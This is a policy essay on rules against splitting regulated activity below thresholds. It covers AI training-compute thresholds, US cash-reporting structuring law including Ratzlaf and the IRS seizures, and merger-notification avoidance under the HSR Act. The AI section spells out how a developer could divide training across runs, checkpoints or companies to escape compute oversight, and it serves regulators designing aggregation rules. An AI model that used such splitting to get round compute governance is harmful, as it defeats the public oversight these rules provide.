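# Rules against splitting a regulated activity to stay under a threshold, and their use for AI training compute

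## How dividing an activity defeats a threshold

Many laws apply only to activities above a certain size, called a threshold. Banks in the United States report cash transactions of more than $10,000, companies notify competition authorities only of large mergers, and since 2023 governments have begun to attach duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A threshold spares small actors the paperwork and lets officials concentrate on large cases. It also gives anyone planning a large activity a reason to split it into pieces that are each too small for the rule to cover. This is called structuring, a term from the law on cash reporting.

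Legislators usually address splitting with two kinds of rule. Under an aggregation rule, the authority adds the separate pieces together before comparing the total with the threshold. Under an anti-avoidance rule, which is broader, the authority may disregard an arrangement made to escape an obligation and apply the law to its substance. These rules have developed over decades in currency reporting, merger control, income tax and commodity trading, whereas rules on AI training are about three years old.

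Suppose that a rule applies to AI training that uses more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A developer plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but divides the work into four training runs of 3 × 10^25 each. A training run is one continuous job that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each run is below the threshold, although the total amount of computation is unchanged. The rule still applies if its threshold covers the four runs combined, but not if it covers each run separately.

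| Unit | Figure to compare with 10^26 | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| One model | 1.2 × 10^26 if all four runs train the same model; 3 × 10^25 if each trains its own | Only in the first case |
| One company | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes, unless the runs belong to different companies |
| One company in one calendar year | 1.2 × 10^26 if all four runs fall in the same year; 6 × 10^25 if two fall on each side of New Year | Only in the first case |

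The EU AI Act counts the cumulative computation used to train a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) noted that the American Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, left it unclear whether later fine-tuning counted. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, warns that "training run" and "model" are both becoming harder to define as developers train in many stages and update their models often.

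### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. Training compute can be estimated from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single NVIDIA A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP) in a week. Multiplying this by the number of processors gives the total for all of them. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the estimate also needs a utilisation rate.

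The other way starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words that make up the training text. The factor of six is a rule of thumb for ordinary language models. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That agrees with the figure for such a model in the European Commission's guidelines, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* equates 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in the example, with the typical training of a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.

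The formula is a simple product, so training on the same data in four runs gives the same total as training on it in one. Checkpoints also make the work easy to divide. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at some point during training. Engineers normally use checkpoints to recover from hardware failures, restarting from the last copy so that they lose hours of work instead of weeks. A developer can also use one to stop training on Friday and resume on Monday, on other machines if necessary, or to hand the partly trained model to someone else. Whether Monday's training counts as a new run depends on how a run is defined, but the model lineage, the chain of earlier weights from which the current ones descend, continues either way.

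Developers can divide training in sequence, with each run continuing from where the last one stopped; in parallel, with separate groups of machines training one model at the same time; or between organisations, with each doing a share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls splitting a run between cloud providers to stay under a reporting threshold "compute structuring", by analogy with financial structuring. Dividing a run in parallel is the most technically demanding of the three. The same paper cites work by Kryś and colleagues on startups that had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. This is progress, but those training runs were still far below 10^26 FLOP.

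### Why regulators count compute at all

Regulators use compute as a proxy for what a model can do and, indirectly, for the harm it might cause. This use is based on empirical regularities known as scaling laws. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors in prediction, and smaller errors tend to go with greater capability. Heim and Koessler also note practical advantages. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold does not affect small firms and universities. Assuming an optimistic rental price for chips, they estimate that the hardware for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million.

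They also concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each answer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold regimes attach no obligation to that use. No aggregation rule will close this gap, because there are no hidden pieces of training to add up.

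Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent because a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model. This argument holds only where the authority counts the total compute across runs. A developer who divides the training uses just as much compute, and may lose little or no capability if the later runs build on the earlier ones. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, training thresholds are effective only if models below the threshold remain harmless. Restarting the count with every run does not ensure that they will.

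### Reporting triggers and caps

Exceeding a threshold may trigger a duty to report, sometimes with further duties such as safety tests, or the threshold may be a cap that nobody may exceed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with both kinds. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state concerned would have to file a report before the run started, and inspectors would have to approve it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which have compute thresholds. All four cap total training compute, somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and three of them add a lower threshold for monitoring or licensing, at exactly one hundredth of the cap.

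The gap between the reporting threshold and the prohibition threshold makes structuring easier to detect. If a developer splits a forbidden project into four runs, each is still large enough to report, and an official who sees four similar reports from one address can ask about them. The developer would have to split the project into more than a hundred runs to avoid reporting any of it.

The two kinds of threshold also differ in what an authority can do after a failure. If a developer files a required report months late, the authority still learns what it wanted to know and can fine the developer for the delay. If a developer breaches a cap, the weights exist once training ends, and a fine does not remove them. The developer can delete its files, but it can hardly prove that no copy survives elsewhere. Scher and colleagues accept this for models that predate their treaty. They reason that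 the weights of many are already public and that preventing people from using them is not feasible, so they restrict further training instead.

In the example of the four runs, the total is 9 × 10^25 after the third run, which is still lawful, and passes 10^26 only with the fourth. An authority that enforces a cap must therefore know about the first three runs, and know that they belong together, before the fourth is complete. An authority that only collects reports can link the runs afterwards.

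### Three tests for adding the pieces together

Legal systems have developed several ways to decide which pieces to add. Most of them are versions or combinations of three tests.

Under an **intent test**, the authority asks whether somebody kept the pieces small to escape the rule. Suppose an office requires a manager's signature for purchases above $1,000, and an employee who wants equipment for $1,800 asks the supplier for two invoices of $900. The employee has broken the rule if the reason was to avoid the signature, but not if the supplier always bills the two items separately. The invoices look the same in both cases, so the evidence has to come from messages, habits and timing. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues applies this kind of test to hardware by forbidding states to disaggregate or reassign chips to evade the duty to place large clusters under monitoring.

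Under a **relatedness test**, the authority decides whether the pieces belong to one undertaking, whatever the motive for dividing them, by looking at their timing, their dependence on each other or their shared result. For example, a town might require a permit for house extensions above 30 square metres. If a family builds 20 square metres in spring and another 20 in autumn, on one foundation and under one roof, the town would count them as a single extension of 40 square metres, even if the family paused only because it had run out of money. The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) between the United States and the Soviet Union addressed the same problem by limiting groups of explosions as well as single ones. It defined a group as explosions at most five seconds apart, with at most 40 kilometres from one site to the next.

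The **common-control test** adds together everything under the same owner, whether or not the parts have anything to do with each other. Suppose that a grant is open to businesses with fewer than 50 employees, and that one owner runs three restaurants through three companies with 20 employees each. Each company qualifies by itself, but an authority applying the test counts 60 employees and refuses the grant. A related difficulty arises in AI because some developers own their data centres, which makes the developer and its supplier of computing power the same company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a company should not escape the rules for cloud customers by labelling its own use as internal.

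The tests can give different results on the same facts. If the four runs in the example build on one another but belong to four independent companies, a relatedness test adds them up and a common-control test does not. If one company trains four unrelated models, the results are reversed. Independent companies that coordinate under an express or implied agreement are acting in concert, and a test of ownership alone does not add up their runs.

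### Two ways to be wrong

Any test of this sort can miss people who divided their work to stay under the threshold and catch people who divided it for ordinary reasons. Developers have many such reasons: chips arrive in batches, machines break down, a budget covers one stage at a time, or a customer wants last year's model adapted to new material.

When evasion is rare, even a fairly accurate test can flag more innocent developers than evaders. Take a hypothetical year with 1,000 projects that consist of several pieces, of which 10 are deliberate evasion. A test that catches nine of those 10, and wrongly flags one in 20 of the rest, will flag nine evaders and about 50 innocent developers. A test that required stronger evidence of evasion would wrongly flag fewer developers but would probably miss more evaders.

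Experts disagree over how much of a model's training should count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, and leave out later fine-tuning. They argue that other firms often fine-tune the same model many times, and that measuring each version again would be a heavy burden for little gain, since fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute of pre-training. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, proposed counting by default all computation that contributes directly to the deployed model's weights, with specific exclusions. They note that DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model in the later stages. Counting only pre-training was reasonable while the later stages were tiny, but the case for it weakens as they grow, because developers have more room to move work into stages the rule ignores.

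How much either error matters depends on what happens above the threshold. If crossing it only triggers a reporting duty, an innocent developer loses some time on a form, so the authority can tolerate a fairly imprecise test. Heim and Koessler reason similarly about compute itself, arguing that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more provisional the duties based on it should be. Both errors are more serious under a cap, because a false alarm stops lawful research and a miss can leave a finished model in circulation.

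## Cash deposits kept below the $10,000 reporting line

A bank in the United States must file a currency transaction report with the Treasury whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress passed because criminals were increasingly using banks. Customers don't need permission for transactions above the threshold, and the bank files the report whether or not it suspects anything. Investigators can then search the reports for signs of money laundering, tax evasion and other crimes.

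Only the bank has to file a report. The Treasury could have required customers to report as well but chose not to, as the U.S. Supreme Court majority noted in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). A customer who splits a deposit therefore hasn't failed to file a required report, so Congress needed a separate law to make the splitting a crime.

### The one-day rule and the structuring offence

The first protection is an aggregation rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. It adds up deposits and withdrawals separately, across all its U.S. branches. A deposit made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday counts toward the next business day.

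The customer's motive does not affect whether a bank must file a report. A shop that deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers one even if the owner does not know the rule exists. The bank must also combine deposits made by different people if it knows they are carrying the same customer's money. The rule is harder to apply to companies with a common owner. FinCEN (2012), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, issued guidance on such companies after an earlier ruling about a man who owned three companies and paid the expenses of some from the account of another. Banks normally presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, and combine their cash deposits only if the owner does not run them independently. Because common ownership alone is not enough, this is a weaker version of the common-control test.

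The rule covers only one business day, and it depends on what a single bank knows. A bank cannot see what its customer deposits at another bank, just as a cloud provider cannot see what a developer rents elsewhere.

Congress addressed both gaps in 1986 with an intent test backed by criminal penalties. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, section 5324 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to cause a bank not to file the report, cause it to file a false one, or structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report. Attempting to structure a transaction, or helping someone else to, is also a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender breaks another federal law at the same time or structures as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

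### An example: $27,000 in three deposits

Suppose that a restaurant owner has $27,000 in cash from ordinary sales and deposits it as three sums of $9,000.

| When and where | Must a bank file a report? | Has the owner committed a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| One business day, one bank | Yes, for $27,000, if the bank knows the deposits are for one person | Only if the purpose was to avoid the report |
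| One business day, three banks | No | Only if the purpose was to avoid the report |
| Saturday, Sunday and Monday, one bank | Yes, because all three count as Monday's | Only if the purpose was to avoid the report |
| Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, one bank | No | Only if the purpose was to avoid the report |

The bank must file a report if the owner's cash deposits there total more than $10,000 in one day, whatever the owner's purpose. Splitting the deposits is a crime only if the owner does it to avoid the report. If the owner makes three $9,000 deposits on Monday in the hope of escaping a report, the bank files one anyway, and the owner has still committed a crime because an attempt is enough. If the owner deposits each day's takings, and these come to $9,000 on each of three days, the bank files nothing and nobody has broken the law.

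The money in the example is lawful, but this is no defence, because neither rule refers to where the cash came from. The report is meant to let officials look at large cash movements and decide which deserve attention. A customer who prevents the report takes that decision away from them, even if the money is clean.

### Ratzlaf v. United States

At first, courts uniformly rejected the argument that a customer had to know structuring was illegal to be convicted of it. One federal appeals court disagreed in 1993, according to *2033. Structuring*, an entry in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. The Supreme Court settled the question in the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino in October 1988. The casino gave him a week to pay, and he came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official explained that the casino would have to report any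 cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for any amount. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks.

The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought cheques for $9,500 each at different banks. At some of them, he and his wife each asked for a cheque, then cancelled the purchase when the bank said it would have to file a report. He paid off $76,000 of the debt this way. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more cheques. The government never claimed he had obtained the money illegally.

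At trial, the judge told the jury that the prosecution had to prove that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. The jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in January 1994 by five votes to four.

The dispute was over the meaning of "willfully". Section 5324 prohibited structuring for the purpose of evading the report, but the penalty was in another section, which applied to a person "willfully violating" the law. Justice Ginsburg reasoned for the majority that "willfully" would add nothing if the purpose of evading the report were enough for a conviction. She also pointed out that appeals courts had read the same word as requiring a purpose to disobey the law when it applied to neighbouring offences. The prosecution therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew his structuring was unlawful.

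The government replied that no ordinary person structures cash innocently, so the act itself showed a bad purpose. The majority disagreed. A small business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or might want to hide his wealth from a former spouse. The majority also cited an 1873 decision on a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more, in which the Court had said that a man who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques avoided the duty lawfully.

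Justice Blackmun dissented, relying on the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He argued that anyone who deliberately keeps a bank from filing a report already knows that the government regulates such transactions, and so can hardly complain of a lack of warning. He noted that nine other federal appeals courts had read the law as the trial judge did, and he predicted that the new requirement to prove knowledge of the law would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority answered that juries could infer this knowledge from a defendant's conduct, as they did for other offences.

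Both sides were partly right. According to the U.S. Department of Justice manual, many pending cases failed because agents had never gathered evidence that the defendants knew structuring was illegal. People already convicted by juries asked the courts to overturn the verdicts. But some prosecutions succeeded even under the stricter test. In *United States v. Simon* (1996), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld the conviction of a stockbroker who had made 14 cash deposits totaling more than $130,000 in about a week. The court held that the jury could infer from the evidence that he knew he was breaking the law.

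In September 1994 Congress replaced this test by giving the structuring offence its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew about the bank's duty to report and intended to evade it, but no longer that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. The business owner in Justice Ginsburg's example, who wants only to avoid an audit, is guilty under the amended law.

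### Proving purpose from patterns

People rarely write down that they are splitting a deposit to avoid a report, so prosecutors usually ask a jury to infer that purpose from the transactions. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. MacPherson* (2005), the defendant had divided a quarter of a million dollars into 32 cash transactions, each below $10,000. The trial judge threw out the jury's guilty verdict for lack of evidence that he knew of the reporting rule and meant to avoid it. The Second Circuit reinstated the verdict because the circumstances as a whole allowed the jury to infer both. It added that a pattern of structured transactions can sometimes be enough by itself. A judge in a later case, available on FindLaw, applied this reasoning to a woman who had made withdrawals at 28 bank branches across California and had opened two new accounts just before her first trip there.

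Defendants often offer another motive for splitting deposits, but this does not help them if they also meant to avoid the report. Beidler deposited $33,000 in eight deposits at seven branches within five hours, according to Cetient's copy of the appeal judgment, *United States v. Beidler*. He told the jury that he had wanted to escape small-town gossip. OpenJurist's *United States v. Beidler* records that he also admitted dividing the cash because he did not want the bank to file a report. Under the law since 1994, that admission is enough to prove the required purpose.

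Investigators can seize money on much less evidence than a jury needs to convict. For a seizure warrant, they must show a judge probable cause. To keep the money through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit over the property itself, the government must show that a violation is more likely than not. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes this evidence in unusual detail. TIGTA's auditors examined how criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used the structuring law. For 235 investigations, they could read the warrant application or a similar document.

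| What the document contained | Share of 235 investigations |
|---|---|
| Cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 89% |
| Cash transactions on consecutive days | 86% |
| Several cash transactions on one day | 64% |
| Interviews with bank employees | 40% |
| Same-day transactions that the bank had added up and reported | 37% |
| Some cash transactions above $10,000 | 29% |
| Interviews with the owner before the seizure | 3% |

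Tellers remembered customers who took back part of their cash when they heard that the bank would have to file a form, which is clear evidence of intent to evade the report. Deposits on consecutive days are much weaker evidence, because any busy restaurant makes them. The transactions above $10,000 count against an intent to evade, because someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to trigger them. Some owners told investigators that their insurance policies restricted them to transactions below $10,000. An owner with such a policy deposits cash whenever it approaches the limit, so their bank statement looks the same as that of someone evading the report.

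Investigators rely on banks to detect most of these patterns. Banks must also file suspicious activity reports when they suspect money laundering or another offence. The threshold is usually $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected violation and on whether the bank can identify a suspect, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. The bank must not tell the customer that it has filed a report. A customer who deposits $9,000 on each of three days avoids the routine form but may prompt a suspicious activity report, which is more damaging. Teams of federal, state and local investigators review the banks' reports to choose their cases.

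An authority applying an intent test to AI training would have much less evidence to go on. A cash business makes hundreds of deposits a year, so a pattern of deposits just under $10,000 soon becomes visible. A developer may train only a few large models in that time, and two or three runs just below a threshold could easily be a coincidence. The authority would need internal plans or messages to show why the developer chose the size of those runs.

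### Seizures of lawful money

Between fiscal years 2012 and 2015, IRS investigators used civil forfeiture to seize $130.6 million in assets in 649 investigations based mainly on structuring. Auditors at the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed a random sample of 301 investigations from the first three of those years. In 278 of them, the auditors could tell where the money came from or whether it was linked to another crime. In 252 of those (91%), they found no sign of an illegal source or of any illegal activity besides the structuring. IRS investigators established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government seized and kept $17.1 million.

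Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Some prosecutors encouraged what they called "quick hit" seizures, in which agents took the money early and then negotiated a settlement. Police forces and other agencies that helped in a case could claim up to 80% of the proceeds. Only one owner in the 252 cases contested the seizure until a judge ruled, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

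The pattern evidence was partly right. The auditors read the records of 229 interviews with owners, and in 141 of them (62%) the owner both knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000 on purpose. Those admissions warrant some caution, because agents read the owners their rights in only five of the interviews, and in 170 the owner learned of the seizure only at the end or not at all. In 54 interviews the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as the insurance restriction, and in 43 of these the auditors found no evidence that the investigators had considered the explanation.

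The investigators took money from some people who probably did not intend to evade the reporting rule, a mistake that any test of purpose risks. Far more often, they took it from people who had broken the structuring law but were not hiding anything the law was meant to uncover. Better evidence of purpose would have prevented only the first mistake. The second happened because evasion itself carried a heavy penalty, and a compute rule that punished every deliberate split would create the same risk for developers of harmless models.

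In October 2014, the month the *New York Times* reported on the seizures, the IRS changed its policy so that investigators would no longer seize money from lawful sources for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. The Department of Justice announced a similar policy the following March. Civil seizure investigations, which had already declined from 241 in 2012 to 171 in fiscal 2014, fell to 22 in fiscal 2015. From June 2016 the IRS sent about 1,860 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back. It did not accept that the seizures had been wrong, and told the auditors that the law did not require the money to come from an illegal source.

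An agency can reverse its own policy, so critics wanted a statute. In April 2017, members of both parties reintroduced a bill to limit the seizures (Money Laundering News, 2017), and Congress adopted the limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to conceal another crime. The owner can also demand a prompt court hearing. The Act did not change the offence itself, so prosecutors can still charge a person who structures lawful money.

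### The government's case for the offence

Before 1986, several federal appeals courts did not treat structuring as a crime. According to the U.S. Department of Justice manual, this hampered prosecutions of people who laundered drug money by converting cash in small amounts. A Senate report of the time gave the example of someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cashier's cheques, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank has to report either transaction.

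Some people split their cash deposits on a scale that is hard to explain by a fear of gossip or burglars. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the U.S. Department of Justice described a man in Oregon who spread $1.5 million in cash across 14 accounts at five banks over about three months in 1988. A jury convicted him on 61 counts of structuring and one of conspiracy.

Requiring banks to add up deposits over a longer period would not solve the problem. If the period were a week, a patient customer would wait eight days between deposits, and banks would have to report many more ordinary shops. An offence based on the customer's purpose has no such cutoff to plan around. It also spares shops that stay below the line for reasons other than avoiding a report, provided investigators read the evidence correctly.

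The finding that 91% of the cases involved lawful money is also weaker evidence against the offence than it seems. The auditors sampled only civil seizures in which structuring was the main legal basis. When investigators also find drugs or fraud, they may well seize the cash under another law, which would keep the case out of the sample. The figure therefore shows how the IRS used one power, but not what share of all people who structure deposits have lawful money.

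Carole House, a former Treasury and White House official, defended the wider system in May 2026 in *Carole House testifies to House Financial Services Committee*. She argued that sanctions, fraud recovery and tax administration all rely on financial records that authorised officials can consult. This is a good reason to require the reports and stop people from evading them, but it does not explain why a shopkeeper with lawful money should lose the whole deposit. Officials could instead require the missing report and impose a modest fine, much as American merger law ignores devices for avoiding notification and still requires it.

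### The threshold and the offence in 2026

The threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, more than half a century after the government set it. Because the government has never adjusted it for inflation, it covers many more everyday transactions than it once did. Anthony, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that $10,000 would originally have bought two Corvettes. A fixed compute threshold likewise covers more developers as chips become cheaper, because more of them can afford to cross it.

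Pressure for a higher threshold has been growing. According to Mondaq's *The "Streamline Act" Seeks To Raise Reporting Thresholds*, senators introduced a bill in October 2025 that would raise it to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation. Banking associations support the bill, arguing that it would reduce paperwork and give investigators fewer but more useful reports. In a June 2026 letter, House Republicans also urged FinCEN to raise its thresholds. The letter put the cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion a year (Orrick, 2026), but that estimate covers all duties under the Act, not only cash reports.

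FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' compliance programmes in April 2026 but left out the cash threshold. In July, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported that the bureau's director had said an increase in the threshold was possible. According to PYMNTS, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that his department was working on a combination of higher thresholds and credit for banks that had known their customers for a long time.

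If the threshold rose to $30,000, the $27,000 in the restaurant example would need no report even if deposited all at once, so splitting it would no longer evade a report. People with somewhat more than $30,000 would then be the ones with a reason to split their deposits.

The government has lowered the reporting line along part of the Mexican border. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. Businesses such as currency exchanges and cheque cashers in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. FinCEN encourages them to file suspicious activity reports on customers who seem to be splitting transactions to stay under that amount. The structuring offence also covers reports required by such orders, so a customer there who divides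 $1,800 into two payments of $900 to avoid the report commits the same crime as Ratzlaf did with his $9,500 cheques.

Prosecutors now seem to win few convictions for structuring. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page from TRAC, a Syracuse University research centre that collects federal enforcement data, lists four convictions for fiscal year 2026. The count may omit cases in which structuring accompanied a more serious charge. A single year's figure also doesn't show whether convictions have fallen, or how many people the law deters from splitting their deposits.

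## Company acquisitions divided to avoid merger notification

When a company splits an acquisition to avoid notifying the American government, the authorities disregard the split and decide whether the acquisition as a whole needed a notification. If it did, they sue for a civil fine. Splitting the acquisition is not a separate crime, unlike structuring cash deposits.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires the buyer and seller in a large acquisition to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which enforce the Act together, and then wait before completing the deal. The waiting period is normally 30 days, according to the law firm Lewis Rice, but the agencies can extend it by asking for more information. According to the FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (1978), which contains the original rules, the Act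 gave the agencies advance notice so that they could ask a court to block a harmful merger before it happened, but did not change which mergers are lawful. Advance notice matters because a court can hardly separate two companies once they have combined their staff, factories and secrets.

Since 17 February 2026, the duty to notify has applied to acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million, up from $126.4 million, according to Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026). The FTC adjusts the threshold every year in line with gross national product, so inflation does not extend it to smaller deals in real terms, as it does with the fixed $10,000 cash threshold. For acquisitions worth up to $535.5 million, the companies must notify only if they also meet tests of their own size. Above that amount, they must notify whatever their size, according to Honigman's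 *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February*. The filing fee starts at $35,000 and rises to $2.46 million for the largest deals.

The HSR threshold falls between a reporting trigger and a cap. Companies may complete a merger above it, but only after they notify regulators and the waiting period ends. If they file the notification after the merger, regulators can no longer prevent it.

### How the agencies add purchases together

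The aggregation rule (LegalFix, *§ 801.13*) requires a buyer of voting shares to add the shares it already holds in a company to those it is about to buy, however long ago it bought them. If the company is listed, the buyer values the shares it already holds at the market price rather than the price it paid, so a rise in the share price brings it closer to the threshold. Shares in the target's subsidiaries also count, as FTC staff confirmed in reply to an enquiry (FTC, 2006).

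When a buyer signs a letter of intent to buy assets such as factories or patents, it must count them together with any other assets that it bought, or agreed to buy, from the same seller in the previous 180 days. It leaves out assets that it has since sold and purchases that have already gone through the notification process.

The order of the purchases can also change the total. If a buyer acquires shares in a company and then some of the company's assets, it must add the two together unless it notified the agencies of the share purchase. It does not add them if it buys the assets first, even when both purchases fall within 180 days, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile. A buyer could therefore sometimes avoid notifying by buying the assets before the shares.

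The FTC attributes every purchase to the buyer's ultimate parent entity, the company or person at the top of the chain of control. Under the FTC's definitions, an owner controls a company if it holds at least 50% of the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. It controls a partnership if it has a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the partnership dissolves. The ultimate parent and everything it controls count as one buyer, even if a subsidiary makes all its own decisions. A company owned equally by two parents counts as part of both. This common-control test is stricter than the one for cash deposits, where banks presume that commonly owned companies are independent.

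The definitions do not treat a foreign state as an entity, so two companies that the same foreign government owns directly count as separate buyers. If legislators copied this definition into a law on training compute, an authority could not add up the compute used by two developers that one foreign government owns directly.

### An example: three buyers with one owner

An investor owns all of a company called North and 60% of a company called South. In 2026 the investor, North and South each buy shares in a listed chemicals company, whose share price stays constant. North also buys a factory and a warehouse from a different company. All the companies meet the size tests, and no exemption applies.

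| Purchase | Total to compare with $133.9 million | Notification needed first? |
|---|---|---|
| March: North buys $70 million of shares | $70 million | No |
| June: South buys $50 million of shares | $120 million | No |
| December: the investor buys $20 million of shares herself | $140 million | Yes |
| The same December purchase, if she owned only 40% of South and had no other control over it | $90 million | No |
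| March: North buys the factory for $80 million; June: it buys the warehouse for $60 million | $140 million | Yes, before it buys the warehouse |
| The same two purchases, but North agrees to buy the warehouse only in December | $60 million | No |

The investor must notify the agencies of her December purchase even though it is the smallest of the three. If her stake in South were 40%, the whole $50 million would be excluded from her total, because the rule counts either all of a company's purchases or none of them. North can avoid a notification for the warehouse by waiting a few months, but waiting does not avoid one for the shares.

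### Rule 801.90

Detailed rules for adding up purchases leave loopholes, so the FTC added a general anti-avoidance rule, Rule 801.90, in 1978. Under this rule, the agencies disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

The FTC illustrates the rule with a chain of 20 hardware shops, each a separate company. The owner wants to sell the whole chain for more than the threshold of $50 million (before annual adjustments). Buyer and seller sign five contracts for four shops each, at $12 million per contract, and complete them on five successive days. The ordinary aggregation rule does not cover this. Once the buyer controls a shop's company, that company no longer belongs to the seller, so the buyer does not add its value to the next purchase. Under Rule 801.90, the agencies would treat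 the five contracts as a single $60 million sale, because they appear intended to avoid the Act.

The agencies thus use an intent test to decide whether to look past the form of the contracts, and something close to a relatedness test to decide what the contracts amount to in substance. Both steps are necessary. FTC staff wrote in 2019 that a buyer that purchases less than the threshold on the open market does not break the rule, even if it meant to avoid a review, because the purchase was too small in substance as well as in form.

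### From the put-call settlements to Novo Nordisk

In the late 1980s the notification threshold was still $15 million. An investor planning a hostile takeover of a listed company could reach it long before owning 5% of the shares, the level at which securities law requires public disclosure. The investor also had to tell the target company about the notification, which revealed the plan early. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's account of the cases under Rule 801.90, some investors avoided this by having an investment bank buy part of the shares. The investor and the bank signed a put-call arrangement, under which the bank could later make the investor buy the shares (a put option) and the investor could make the bank sell them (a call option). Because the bank and the investor had no common owner, the rules, read literally, did not require anyone to add their shares together.

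The FTC argued that the bank was buying as the investor's agent, and that the investor had therefore crossed the threshold without notifying anyone. The Department of Justice sued the investors at the FTC's request, and they settled in April 1988. One of them, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000. The FTC did not need a separate rule on acting in concert, such as the one in commodity law, because its definition of holding shares already includes holding them through an agent.

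Beazer, a British construction company, also used a partnership to avoid notification. In September and October 1987 it bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American chemical and construction company, staying $200,000 below the $15 million threshold. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions. None of the three partners held 50% or more, so none of them controlled the partnership under the FTC's definitions. The partnership was new and had no balance sheet, so it did not meet the size test itself. The partnership then bought more than $15 million of Koppers shares without filing a notification.

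Beazer did notify the agencies when one of its companies made a public offer for Koppers. The offer closed in June 1988, and in January 1989 Beazer bought the two institutions' Koppers shares under put-call arrangements that the partners had negotiated in advance. The agencies sued in August 1992, nearly five years after the first purchases, and Beazer settled for $760,000. The prearranged buyout was important evidence that the institutions were only holding the shares until Beazer could buy them.

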